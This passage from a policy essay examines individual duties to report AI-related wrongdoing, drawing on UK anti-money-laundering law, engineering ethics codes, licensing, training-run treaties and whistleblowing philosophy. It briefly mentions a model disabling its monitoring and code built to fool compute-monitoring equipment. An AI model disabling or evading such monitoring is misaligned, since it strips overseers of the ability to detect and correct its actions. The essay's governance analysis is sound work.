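Unlike SB 53, a rule of this kind for AI developers would start a deadline when a researcher recorded seeing a model disable its monitoring, and would make a particular executive personally liable for failing to report it. Such a rule is much easier to apply in the nuclear industry, where an inspector can recognise a fault by comparing a valve with its written specification, before she knows whether the fault is dangerous. Nobody can yet write an equally exact specification for how a large AI model should behave.

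### The British crime of not reporting

The British law applies to a much larger group of people. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002), somebody in a bank, an accountancy firm, an estate agency or another business in the "regulated sector" commits a crime if:

- she knows or suspects that another person is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to know or suspect it;
- the information came to her in the course of that business;
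- she can identify the person or locate the money, or the information may help somebody else to do so;
- she does not pass it on as soon as is practicable.

"Suspects" sets a low standard. The Court of Appeal held in 2006 that a person suspects something if she thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. The "reasonable grounds" wording amounts to a test of negligence, according to the government's notes on the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002). An employee can commit the offence without suspecting anything, if a reasonable person in her position would have been suspicious.

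She is not guilty if she had a reasonable excuse for not reporting, or if she suspected nothing and her employer never gave her the required training. A court must also consider whether she followed approved guidance for her industry. Lawyers need not report what they learn in legally privileged circumstances.

An employee can meet her duty by telling the firm's nominated officer, whom the employer appoints to receive such reports. The officer must then decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with the National Crime Agency, and commits a separate offence by wrongly failing to. The employee therefore does not have to judge whether a crime took place or deal with the police, but she also does not control whether the officer files a report. Staff at NatWest flagged a jeweller's enormous cash deposits internally at least 11 times between 2012 and 2016, but the bank filed no report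 on the jeweller until the agency told it in 2014 that an investigation was already under way. A court later fined NatWest £265 million.

Section 337 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* calls some reports "protected disclosures", which in this Act means that they do not breach any restriction on disclosing information. A bank therefore cannot sue an employee who makes such a report for breaking a confidentiality clause. Protection from dismissal comes from British employment law. It is a crime for bank staff to tip off a customer about a report. A cloud company that suspects a customer is under no such restriction, and may alert the customer just by asking questions.

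A banker who suspects an account holds criminal money is in a similar position to the engineer in Malaysia who must stop servicing illegally exported chips. Moving the money could itself be a crime, so the bank can first ask the National Crime Agency for consent. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. A refusal freezes the transaction for another 31 days, which a judge can extend in stages to 186. The bank therefore gets an answer or permission to proceed by a known date.

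### Few prosecutions

Prosecutors hardly ever charge anyone with failing to report. Ministry of Justice figures show 21 cases against individual employees under section 330 from 2012 to 2021, with 16 convictions. *Corruption & economic crime prosecutions on the rise* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026) counts only two convictions of regulated professionals in the past seven years. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks, had prosecuted nobody for the offence when it answered an information request in 2023 (*Information on Proceeds of Crime Act*).

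Part of the reason is historical. The attorney general told Parliament in 2002 that the offence would apply only where somebody had planned or carried out money laundering, and prosecutors followed that policy until June 2021, according to the Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences*. They will now consider charges even without enough evidence of laundering (Pinsent Masons, 2021). The change does not seem to have produced many cases.

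A lawyer who obtained the Justice Ministry figures suggested that the people charged were probably involved in the crime, not careless clerks. If so, the law's negligence test is mostly a threat, though bank staff appear to take it seriously.

### Nearly 870,000 reports a year

British firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. That is almost 2,400 a day, and 87 percent more than in 2017–18. The number peaked at about 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

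The most careful evidence on the quality of these reports comes from the Law Commission (2019), the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales. It read 536 requests for consent and 100 ordinary reports to check whether each showed the "more than fanciful" possibility that the courts require. It found that 15 percent of the requests and 13 percent of the ordinary reports did not.

The sample was only 100, so the true share among ordinary reports could be from about 7 to 21 percent. If the share were still 13 percent today, more than 110,000 reports a year would be legally unnecessary.

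The commission traced much of this to personal liability. People with a duty to report told it that the low threshold for reporting and the risk of prison for the individual rather than the firm made them overly cautious. They reported to protect themselves, whatever they thought of the customer. Complicated rules and confusion about what "suspicion" meant made the problem worse.

Still, about 85 percent of the reports met the legal test. Most weak reports therefore comply with the law, which requires reporting even on very thin evidence. Only 52.4 percent of the requests for consent gave any objective reason for the suspicion. The commission recommended official guidance on what suspicion means, and further research on whether to raise the threshold to require such reasons. The UK government's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) rejected both recommendations.

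Unnecessary reports also harm the people they name. The Law Commission's *Money Laundering* (2025), a reissued summary of the same review, describes a barrister whose bank restricted his accounts over Christmas and left him with £20 in cash. He got an urgent court order, and a friend paid the fees. The bank closed his accounts anyway, and he had great difficulty opening new ones.

The system arguably works better than these figures suggest. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that reports helped to deny criminals £230.4 million in 2022–23, or 36 percent of all the assets denied that year. International assessors found in 2018 that the reports contributed to about 1,400 money-laundering convictions a year. That is about one conviction for every 330 reports, but a report that leads to no conviction may still give police a phone number they need for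 another case. Three specialists, two of them former detective superintendents, told the commission that police did not tell the people writing the reports which ones had been useful. Spotlight on Corruption (2026) was still asking for better feedback.

In *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, a commentary for the security think tank RUSI, Helena Wood accepts that fear of punishment drives some of the reporting. But she thinks the commission paid too much attention to whether reports were easy to process. She argues that nobody can say what the right number of reports is, and that what matters is whether police can act on them.

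The figures by profession make it harder to attribute the volume of reports to personal liability alone. Banks, building societies and electronic-money firms filed about 86 percent of the reports in 2024–25. Solicitors filed about 2,200 and estate agents 890, although Spotlight on Corruption considers both professions instrumental in laundering the proceeds of major corruption. All of them face the same five years in prison. Banks handle far more transactions, but they also have software that flags unusual payments, large compliance departments, and a regulator that has fined them hundreds of millions of pounds. The duty probably produces many reports where firms have the systems to generate them and fear their supervisor, and few elsewhere.

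### What a similar duty would do to data centres

A British-style duty would help the engineer in Malaysia in one respect, by sparing her the choice between her employer and a foreign regulator. She could fulfil the duty by telling the compliance officer about the Shanghai customer, and he would commit a crime if he wrongly failed to pass her report on.

Data centres have a few large customers, so the barrister's experience is a bigger worry for them than the volume of reports. A bank can close a troublesome customer's account. Similarly, a data-centre manager who risks prison for missing a restricted company might turn away every customer with a Chinese director or a complicated ownership structure. Most of those customers would be innocent, and no regulator would hear that they had been turned away.

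Bankers may already have to report some chip smuggling. The British reporting duty covers the proceeds of any crime, including conduct abroad that would be a crime if it happened in Britain. If a smuggler used false leases to obtain servers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, the money he made from them could well be the proceeds of fraud, and a London banker who suspected this would have to report it. It is much less certain that the duty would cover a rental that broke only American licensing rules, without any deceit. In the United States, the duty to report suspicious payments falls mainly on the bank. Since 2023, the Treasury and BIS have asked banks to put a special code on reports of suspected export control evasion.

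A bank employee who processes the payment for a smuggled server may have a legal duty to report, while the technician who installs the server has none. The British statistics for the year do include 46 reports from software companies.

### What the computing codes require

Codes of ethics in computing also use strong language about danger. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, tells its members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". Its 2018 code adds that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, but that careless reporting can also do harm. Members of the IEEE, the main international body for electrical and electronic engineers, commit to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". A joint code for software engineers, which the ACM and the IEEE's computer society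 approved in the late 1990s, requires them to disclose to appropriate persons or authorities "any actual or potential danger to the user, the public, or the environment".

A safety researcher who believed that a model could help someone make a virus would breach all three duties by keeping quiet. An engineer who kept quiet about an unlicensed rental of computing power probably would not, because the duties depend on danger rather than illegality.

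None of these codes names an authority to report to, and only the IEEE's has anything like a deadline. Their main weakness is that the penalty for breaking them is light. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, but membership is voluntary. An expelled researcher may lose a magazine subscription and conference discounts, but can still work at an AI laboratory. Most AI engineers need no licence, so no professional body can bar them from practice. The codes also don't protect members from being dismissed for following them.

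The codes may still matter a little in court, where an employee who sues over her dismissal can cite one as evidence that her report was responsible and not malicious. A legislature could also write a code's wording into law, as British Columbia did when it decided what its professions' codes must contain.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Licensing would give the codes the penalty they lack. An engineer who could lose her right to practise would have a strong reason to report. She would also find it easier to tell her manager "I could lose my licence" than "I think you're wrong", and the manager couldn't solve the problem by finding a more compliant engineer if every engineer had the same duty. Because the duty would attach to the person rather than the job, it would cover self-employed technicians, whom SB 53 leaves out, and would follow researchers from one laboratory to the next.

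The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could make its missile-defence software trustworthy. He argued for licensing software engineers, saying the public deserved the same assurance of competence from them as from people who design bridges. Training might also improve the reports, because much defensive reporting in Britain comes from people who don't understand what they are legally required to do.

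Software engineers have mostly resisted licensing. In 1999 the ACM opposed it as premature and argued that it would not make software more reliable. Texas had begun licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national examination followed in 2013. The examiners decided to drop it after five sittings had drawn 81 candidates in total. Hardly anyone wanted a licence, because the law did not require one and employers did not ask for it. In Canada, the law restricts the title "engineer". Technology companies complained that this made it harder to recruit, and in 2023 Alberta changed its rules so that they could call their staff software engineers without registering them.

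That history shows that optional licensing fails, which is not quite the same as showing that compulsory licensing would. The practical objections to a compulsory licence are more serious:

- An examination needs a settled body of knowledge. Structural engineers have agreed methods for calculating whether a beam will hold, but AI researchers have no agreed method for showing that a large model is safe, and an exam on current techniques would be out of date within a year or two.
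- It is hard to say who would need the licence. Physicists, mathematicians and self-taught programmers all work on large models, and a rule broad enough to include them would also catch students and people who publish free software.
- One engineer can put her seal on the drawings for a bridge. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and each could reasonably assume that somebody else had reported the problem.
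- A licence stops at the border. California could license every engineer in San Francisco without reaching the ones who look after the chips in Malaysia.

Another common objection to licensing is that it lets people already in a profession keep others out and charge more. AI engineers are well paid, so a licensing board run by them would need oversight.

On balance, the case for licensing all AI engineers looks weak, at least as a way to get reports. The nuclear and banking rules make individuals personally liable without requiring a professional licence. They attach a legal duty to a named job, such as vice-president of a valve company or a bank's nominated officer. A legislature could do the same for the executive who approves a frontier model's release and the compliance officer who checks a data centre's largest customers. It could require every other employee only to tell one of them,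 and protect anyone who went straight to the regulator.

A narrow duty has its own weakness, as the NatWest case shows. People who warn the named officer have done all that the law requires, even if the officer doesn't pass their warnings on. They can still report to the authorities themselves, but each of them has a good excuse not to.

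## Proposals to license or cap large training runs

Training a large model does not yet require a permit in the United States, Britain or the EU. Several proposals would change this by letting a government stop a run, and a draft treaty would ban the largest runs. These proposals mostly place the duty to report on companies or governments, but an older idea from nuclear disarmament would place it on every citizen.

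### The cluster reports of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had the beginnings of a register under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report plans to train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

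A cluster was large enough if its chips were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s if one counts 8-bit operations, or about 100,000 if one counts 16-bit operations. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month, so the two thresholds roughly matched.

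The order applied to individuals as well as companies, but only if they owned or were building a cluster. An engineer who worked in an unreported cluster had no duty to tell anybody. Owners did not need permission to build or run a cluster, so no cluster could be unlicensed. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

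### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

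The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own models on a trial basis. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

This is closer to a veto than to a licence, because a company could train a model unless the government objected. But some training would be illegal from the start, such as a run without the required risk assessment. Using a new model too early would also be illegal. For example, an engineer might notice, 20 days after a model is finished, that it is writing the training code for the next one. Counting chips would not reveal this, because the company may lawfully run the model on the same chips for other purposes.

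Under the plan, companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). None of the five principles that La Nación lists concerns whistleblowers, so the engineer would have to rely on other laws for protection. An embedded evaluator would be the obvious person to tell, but she might question his independence. Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan, argues that many potential evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

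An earlier bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress was weaker. It would have let the government block a model's release or operation only through a federal court in Washington, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that, under the bill, AI companies might have paid the evaluators' salaries.

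Members of Congress have their own proposals. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. They would also have to report incidents and faults to the government, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing "artificial superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities".

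Employees would find some of these rules much easier to apply than others. If a training run continues after the commerce secretary has suspended it, a technician can recognise the violation without knowing anything about the model. Under the Sanders–Casar ban, the technician would have to judge whether the model matched human cognition, a question on which experts would disagree.

All the reporting duties that WLRN and Mandiner describe fall on companies. Individuals would get protection mainly from other measures. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed adding whistleblower protections to the annual defence bill, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, contains its own. Sayidali and colleagues note that these proposals would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view.

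A federal licensing law would help some whistleblowers even if it had no whistleblower provisions. If a frightening training run in Texas lacked the required federal approval, an engineer in San Francisco would have a violation to report, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect her.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could remove SB 53's protection for people who report dangers that break no law. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws.

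### A draft treaty with a ban on large runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would go much further. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. It would limit training by the number of operations:

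| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing before it starts |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. A training run on the 1,500 H100s in the Malaysian data centre would need approval if it lasted longer than about five hours, and would reach the banned size in less than three weeks.

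The treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government had declared to the coalition's technical body. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so anyone who stayed below the limit would struggle to carry out a banned run. Governments would have 120 days to find and move all the larger clusters, and would have to update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days.

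Governments would have to report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it began. If they discovered an unauthorised run, they would have to report and halt it. Individuals would have no duty to report, but the draft would protect anyone who gave credible information in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, or cancel their visas. Nondisclosure agreements could not prevent such reports, and members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft also provides for unspecified "incentives". In their commentary, Scher and colleagues consider payment but warn that governments may see it as paying citizens to betray their countries.

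Two other provisions would make this protection less reliable. The technical body would have to protect the whistleblower's identity, but it would also have to pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered, and the details in a report can identify its author even if it gives no name. If only six people knew about a secret laboratory in China, the Chinese government might quickly work out which of them had reported it.

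The coalition might not be able to act on the report either. A surprise inspection would require unanimous approval from an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. The draft would still permit other countries to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

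### What insiders can reveal

A treaty like this would need ways to catch governments that cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six. Three use either security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The technical methods need years of development, while governments could start interviewing people fairly soon.

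Inspectors can count the chips at a site and measure its electricity use to estimate how hard they are working. They may still miss a safety test with invented results, code written to fool the monitoring equipment, or a forbidden training run that a company has declared as weather simulation. The researchers and engineers who did this work would know about it. Inspectors also can't count chips at a site they have never heard of, but the electricians who wired it and the accountants who handled the payments could tell them where it is.

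An employee may have useful information without knowing that anyone has broken a rule. Suppose a company declares that a project used 500 chips, and a researcher remembers using 5,000. She may have assumed the project was lawful, but inspectors who learned of the discrepancy would know where to look.

It is hard for a whistleblower to report this safely. Encrypted messages do not help much if her government has a camera behind her desk or has tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues propose that the treaty require companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby office secured by the inspectors. Everyone would go and stay for the same length of time, so a whistleblower's visit would look like all the others.

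At the office, each employee could use a computer supervised by both the company and the inspectors to read the company's declarations about her own work. Neither could see her screen. The inspectors could ask only an agreed set of questions, which would limit what they learned about trade secrets. The company could later ask its staff whether the inspectors had kept to the agreed questions.

OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors gives its staff much less privacy when they contact an assessor. In November 2026 the company announced that people from four organisations, including Apollo Research, would work inside it. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI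 says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another of Apollo's conditions. Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These conditions protect OpenAI's secrets and may prevent some mistakes, but an employee whom OpenAI has not approved can't discuss a serious concern with Apollo in depth without OpenAI finding out.

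### How a state could defeat the method

A government that wanted to cheat could use a small, trusted team, watch them closely, and tell each member only what they needed to know. It could also send impostors to the inspectors or leave the most important researchers off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare the list with scientific publications and check whether each person has the knowledge the job requires.

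The size of the team matters a great deal. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Suppose that each person on a secret project decides independently whether to report it. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of people and *p* is each one's chance of reporting. With invented values for *p*, the results are:

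| People on the project | Each has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A state that cut its team from 287 people to 20, and chose people who were ten times less likely to talk, would reduce its risk of exposure from 94 percent to 2 percent. The real risk for a large team is probably lower than the figure in the table, because people do not decide independently. If the police arrest one person's family, everyone else becomes less likely to talk.

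As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people. People will still have to build the data centre, supply the chips and give the orders, but the researchers who best understand what the computing is for are the easiest to replace.

### Rotblat's proposal and the Vanunu case

Disarmament campaigners faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime American bomb project and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, proposed "societal verification". Every disarmament treaty would require its members to pass laws making it every citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international body. American researchers had discussed a similar idea in the 1950s under the name "inspection by the people".

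The MIRI draft would give professionals the right to report but would not require them to. Under Rotblat's proposal, by contrast, a technician who discovered a secret weapons plant would break the law by not reporting it, even if her own government had built it.

Mordechai Vanunu was in almost exactly that position. He worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985 and secretly photographed an underground plant that produced plutonium for weapons. American officials had visited the centre in the 1960s without finding the plant. The Sunday Times published Vanunu's account in October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought.

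By the time the story appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners.

Vanunu's case supports Rotblat's belief that an ordinary employee can reveal what official visitors have missed, but it also suggests that such disclosures will be rare. More than 2,000 people worked at the centre, and in over twenty years Vanunu was the only one known to have given the public detailed evidence. His disclosure did not make Israel give up its weapons.

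A duty like the one Rotblat proposed would not have applied to Vanunu, because Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He had no treaty violation to report and no international body obliged to protect him. The MIRI draft would partly fill this gap, since it also covers activities outside the treaty that pose a serious risk of human extinction. But a promise of asylum would not have stopped the agents who abducted him in Rome. He would have needed guards, and probably a new identity, before the newspaper published anything.

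### Whether everyone should have the duty

A universal duty would probably persuade some people to report who would otherwise stay silent. If it raised each person's chance of reporting from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report from a team of 20 would rise from 18 to 33 percent. A government planning a secret run would also have to worry about every electrician and accountant who might take the duty seriously, and excluding them all would make the project slower and more expensive.

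The duty could also reduce the stigma of informing. A person who reports a violation can seem disloyal if the law leaves the choice to her. If all her colleagues had the same duty, she could tell them she had only done what the law required of them all.

People can misuse a duty to report by denouncing someone they dislike. Under the MIRI draft, a rack of three servers could be illegal, and few passers-by could tell it from lawful equipment. If people risked punishment for staying silent, many would report whatever they saw, as British bank staff often do. The draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, so inspectors could follow up only a tiny share of those reports.

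Secrecy laws are a harder problem. An American official who gives classified information to an international body without permission can go to prison. China's counter-espionage law requires citizens to report spying, so if the authorities treated an engineer's message to the coalition as spying, her colleagues would be legally required to report her. A treaty could require its members to change such laws, but a government that was secretly breaking the treaty would be unlikely to respect the rights of the person who exposed it.

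The people with the most valuable information may also be in the most danger. The Massachusetts law on reporting violent crime excuses witnesses who could not report safely. A treaty with the same exception would excuse most people inside a secret project in an authoritarian state. Without the exception, they could face punishment for failing to risk their lives.

That threat would be mostly empty in practice, because citizens' own governments would have to enforce the duty, and no government would prosecute its citizens for not reporting its own violation. The MIRI draft therefore seems right to offer protection and asylum without a universal duty, at least where the state itself is the violator.

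A duty to report makes more sense when a company hides a cluster from a government that obeys the treaty. The person who discovers it can go to her own authorities, who want the information and can protect her, and she doesn't have to reveal state secrets. Even then, the duty could be limited to chip suppliers and data-centre operators, who would know about most large clusters and are much better able than a passer-by to recognise an illegal one.

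## When silence is wrong: the moral arguments for an individual duty

Most laws on AI chips and AI safety leave an employee free to report or stay silent. Whether she ought to report is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about where such a duty would come from. Richard De George bases it on the harm a report can prevent, Michael Davis on the employee's own part in the wrong, and Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola on her role in the organisation. So they also disagree about who has to speak up and when.

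### Easy rescue and De George's conditions

Almost everyone accepts that we must save people from serious danger when doing so requires little sacrifice. Someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond because he wants to keep his shoes dry has done something badly wrong. An employee who could prevent a death by sending one email seems to have much the same duty to act.

The limits of this duty of easy rescue are less clear. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* traces it to a direct physical encounter with the person in danger, which would exclude victims whom the rescuer never meets. BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) raises the opposite worry, that a duty to everyone who needs help could become an enormous burden even if each rescue is easy. It also suggests that the duty may require more than small sacrifices, since doctors' duties to warn seem to, and it describes a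 stricter professional duty for some medical staff. An engineer might have a similar duty when her training lets her see a danger that others would miss.

De George, an American philosopher who wrote about business ethics, proposed a test for engineers and other workers in large companies. According to *DeGeorge's Conditions*, which quotes him, they may go public about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
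- they have told their superiors;
- their immediate superiors have not dealt with the problem, and they have tried every other channel in the company, up to the board of directors.

De George adds two conditions for a duty to go public. The engineer must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will prevent the harm. LLRX, a legal research site, describes a report that meets all five conditions as "minimally decent Samaritanism", the least that a decent person would do for a stranger. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* gives a version in which the chance of success must also be worth the risk to the person who reports.

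The test is strict because an unjustified report can harm a company and the people who work there. But an engineer who reports without meeting every condition has not necessarily done wrong. If she learns at midnight that an unsafe bridge will open at dawn, nobody could reasonably expect her to wait for a board meeting before reporting it.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and he had evidence that they worked less well in the cold. On 27 January 1986, the day before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, the forecast for lift-off was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch they had experience of.

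NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly could have tried to reach someone more senior at NASA that night. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still opposed the launch. The commission thought those officials were highly unlikely to have gone ahead if they had known all the facts, so a phone call might have saved the crew.

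De George's test probably did not require Boisjoly to make that call. He had no way of knowing that nobody had told the senior officials. His evidence was also incomplete, because he could show that cold made the seals perform worse but not exactly how they would behave at 26°F. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly writes that he felt helpless after the managers ignored his advice. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) argue that it is generally wrong to blame people for what they could not reasonably be expected to prevent.

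NSPE's *Whistleblowing* points out that Boisjoly became known as a whistleblower for what he did after the disaster. At an early hearing of the presidential commission, a NASA official testified that Thiokol had some concerns but approved the launch, leaving out that its managers had overruled the engineers. Boisjoly's colleague Allan McDonald spoke up from the audience to correct him, according to Michigan Public (2021). Company lawyers had advised the engineers to answer only yes or no, but Boisjoly gave a member of the commission a packet of his memos about the seals.

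Boisjoly testified after the astronauts had died. On a simple reading of De George's test, he had no duty to testify because there was no harm left to prevent, but Davis disagrees.

### Davis: a duty that comes from taking part

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, sets out a different theory. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his view that the duty should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". A person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for it, if:

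- she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation that she belongs to voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks up;
- both beliefs are justified and true.

Boisjoly fits this description. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, his account of the investigation, he describes spending hours explaining the joints to managers. He later realised they were using his explanations to appear knowledgeable while telling the commission half-truths. If he had kept quiet, his work would have helped them mislead it.

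Davis compares the whistleblower to a driver who causes an accident. The driver must stay and help, even if helping requires a large sacrifice and probably won't do much good. A passer-by would have a weaker duty to help. Likewise, someone who has contributed to a wrong must do what she reasonably can to put it right, without first working out whether a report will succeed.

Davis thinks De George's account conflicts with the facts about whistleblowers in three ways. First, they usually suffer heavily for reporting, so a rescue that requires little sacrifice is a strange analogy for their duty. Second, many of them reveal wrongs that threaten no serious harm, such as a false record. Third, they often fail. On De George's account, Harry Markopolos's duty to warn the SEC about Bernard Madoff weakened each time it ignored him, because he had less reason to expect the next warning to work.

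De George's defenders can reasonably reply that a duty that rarely applies may still be the right one, and that people can have good reason to expect success even if they fail. The Challenger is also a poor example of a case without harm, because NASA intended to fly shuttles again. Boisjoly wrote that he wanted the whole truth told "so that the program could go forward with proper corrective measures". He saw NASA engineers spend weeks looking for a cause other than the cold. If the commission had accepted another cause, another crew might have flown with the same seals.

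A better example for Davis would be a researcher who helped write a misleading safety report about a model that the company has since deleted. The model no longer endangers anyone, but she has helped deceive people. Under De George's test, she has no duty to correct the report, which seems wrong.

But Davis's theory places no duty on people who had no part in the wrong. A bank clerk who saw proof that a chemical plant was about to explode would surely have to tell someone. De George's account, or the duty of easy rescue, explains this case much better. A person can have both a duty to prevent harm and a duty not to take part in wrongdoing, so we don't need to choose one source of duty for everyone.

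### Ceva and Bocchiola: a duty that comes with a role

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of the ordinary practices by which an organisation's members hold each other accountable. They argue that it may be praiseworthy as an act of individual dissent, but is not then a duty.

People in an organisation have powers for a purpose, and their colleagues can ask how they are using those powers. If a purchasing officer notices that a colleague keeps approving invoices from his wife's company, she should raise it as routinely as she would raise an arithmetic mistake. She doesn't need to prove a crime or expect a disaster. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021) argue in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* that an institution's own members have the main responsibility for overseeing and correcting what it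 does.

In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) contrast this view with theories that treat whistleblowing as a last resort. They discuss both using the case of Edward Snowden, who revealed secret American surveillance programmes in 2013. They think the two views work best together, because an extraordinary act of conscience and a routine report need different justifications.

If reporting is part of the job, much of the burden falls on employers, who should provide a safe way to report and expect people to use it. This approach works less well when the people at the top are responsible for the wrongdoing, because they also control the reporting channel. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticises a related account by Ceva and Ferretti, arguing that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and that people in a hierarchy differ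 in how much power they have to resist and therefore in how responsible they are.

### What the engineer in Malaysia ought to do

The engineer has discovered that a Shanghai company is using 1,500 H100s in her data centre without the American licence the rental needs. Suppose she has told her managers, the compliance officer and finally the directors, but the rental continues. She has stopped working on the chips, and her employer has moved her to another site. She does not know what the customer is training.

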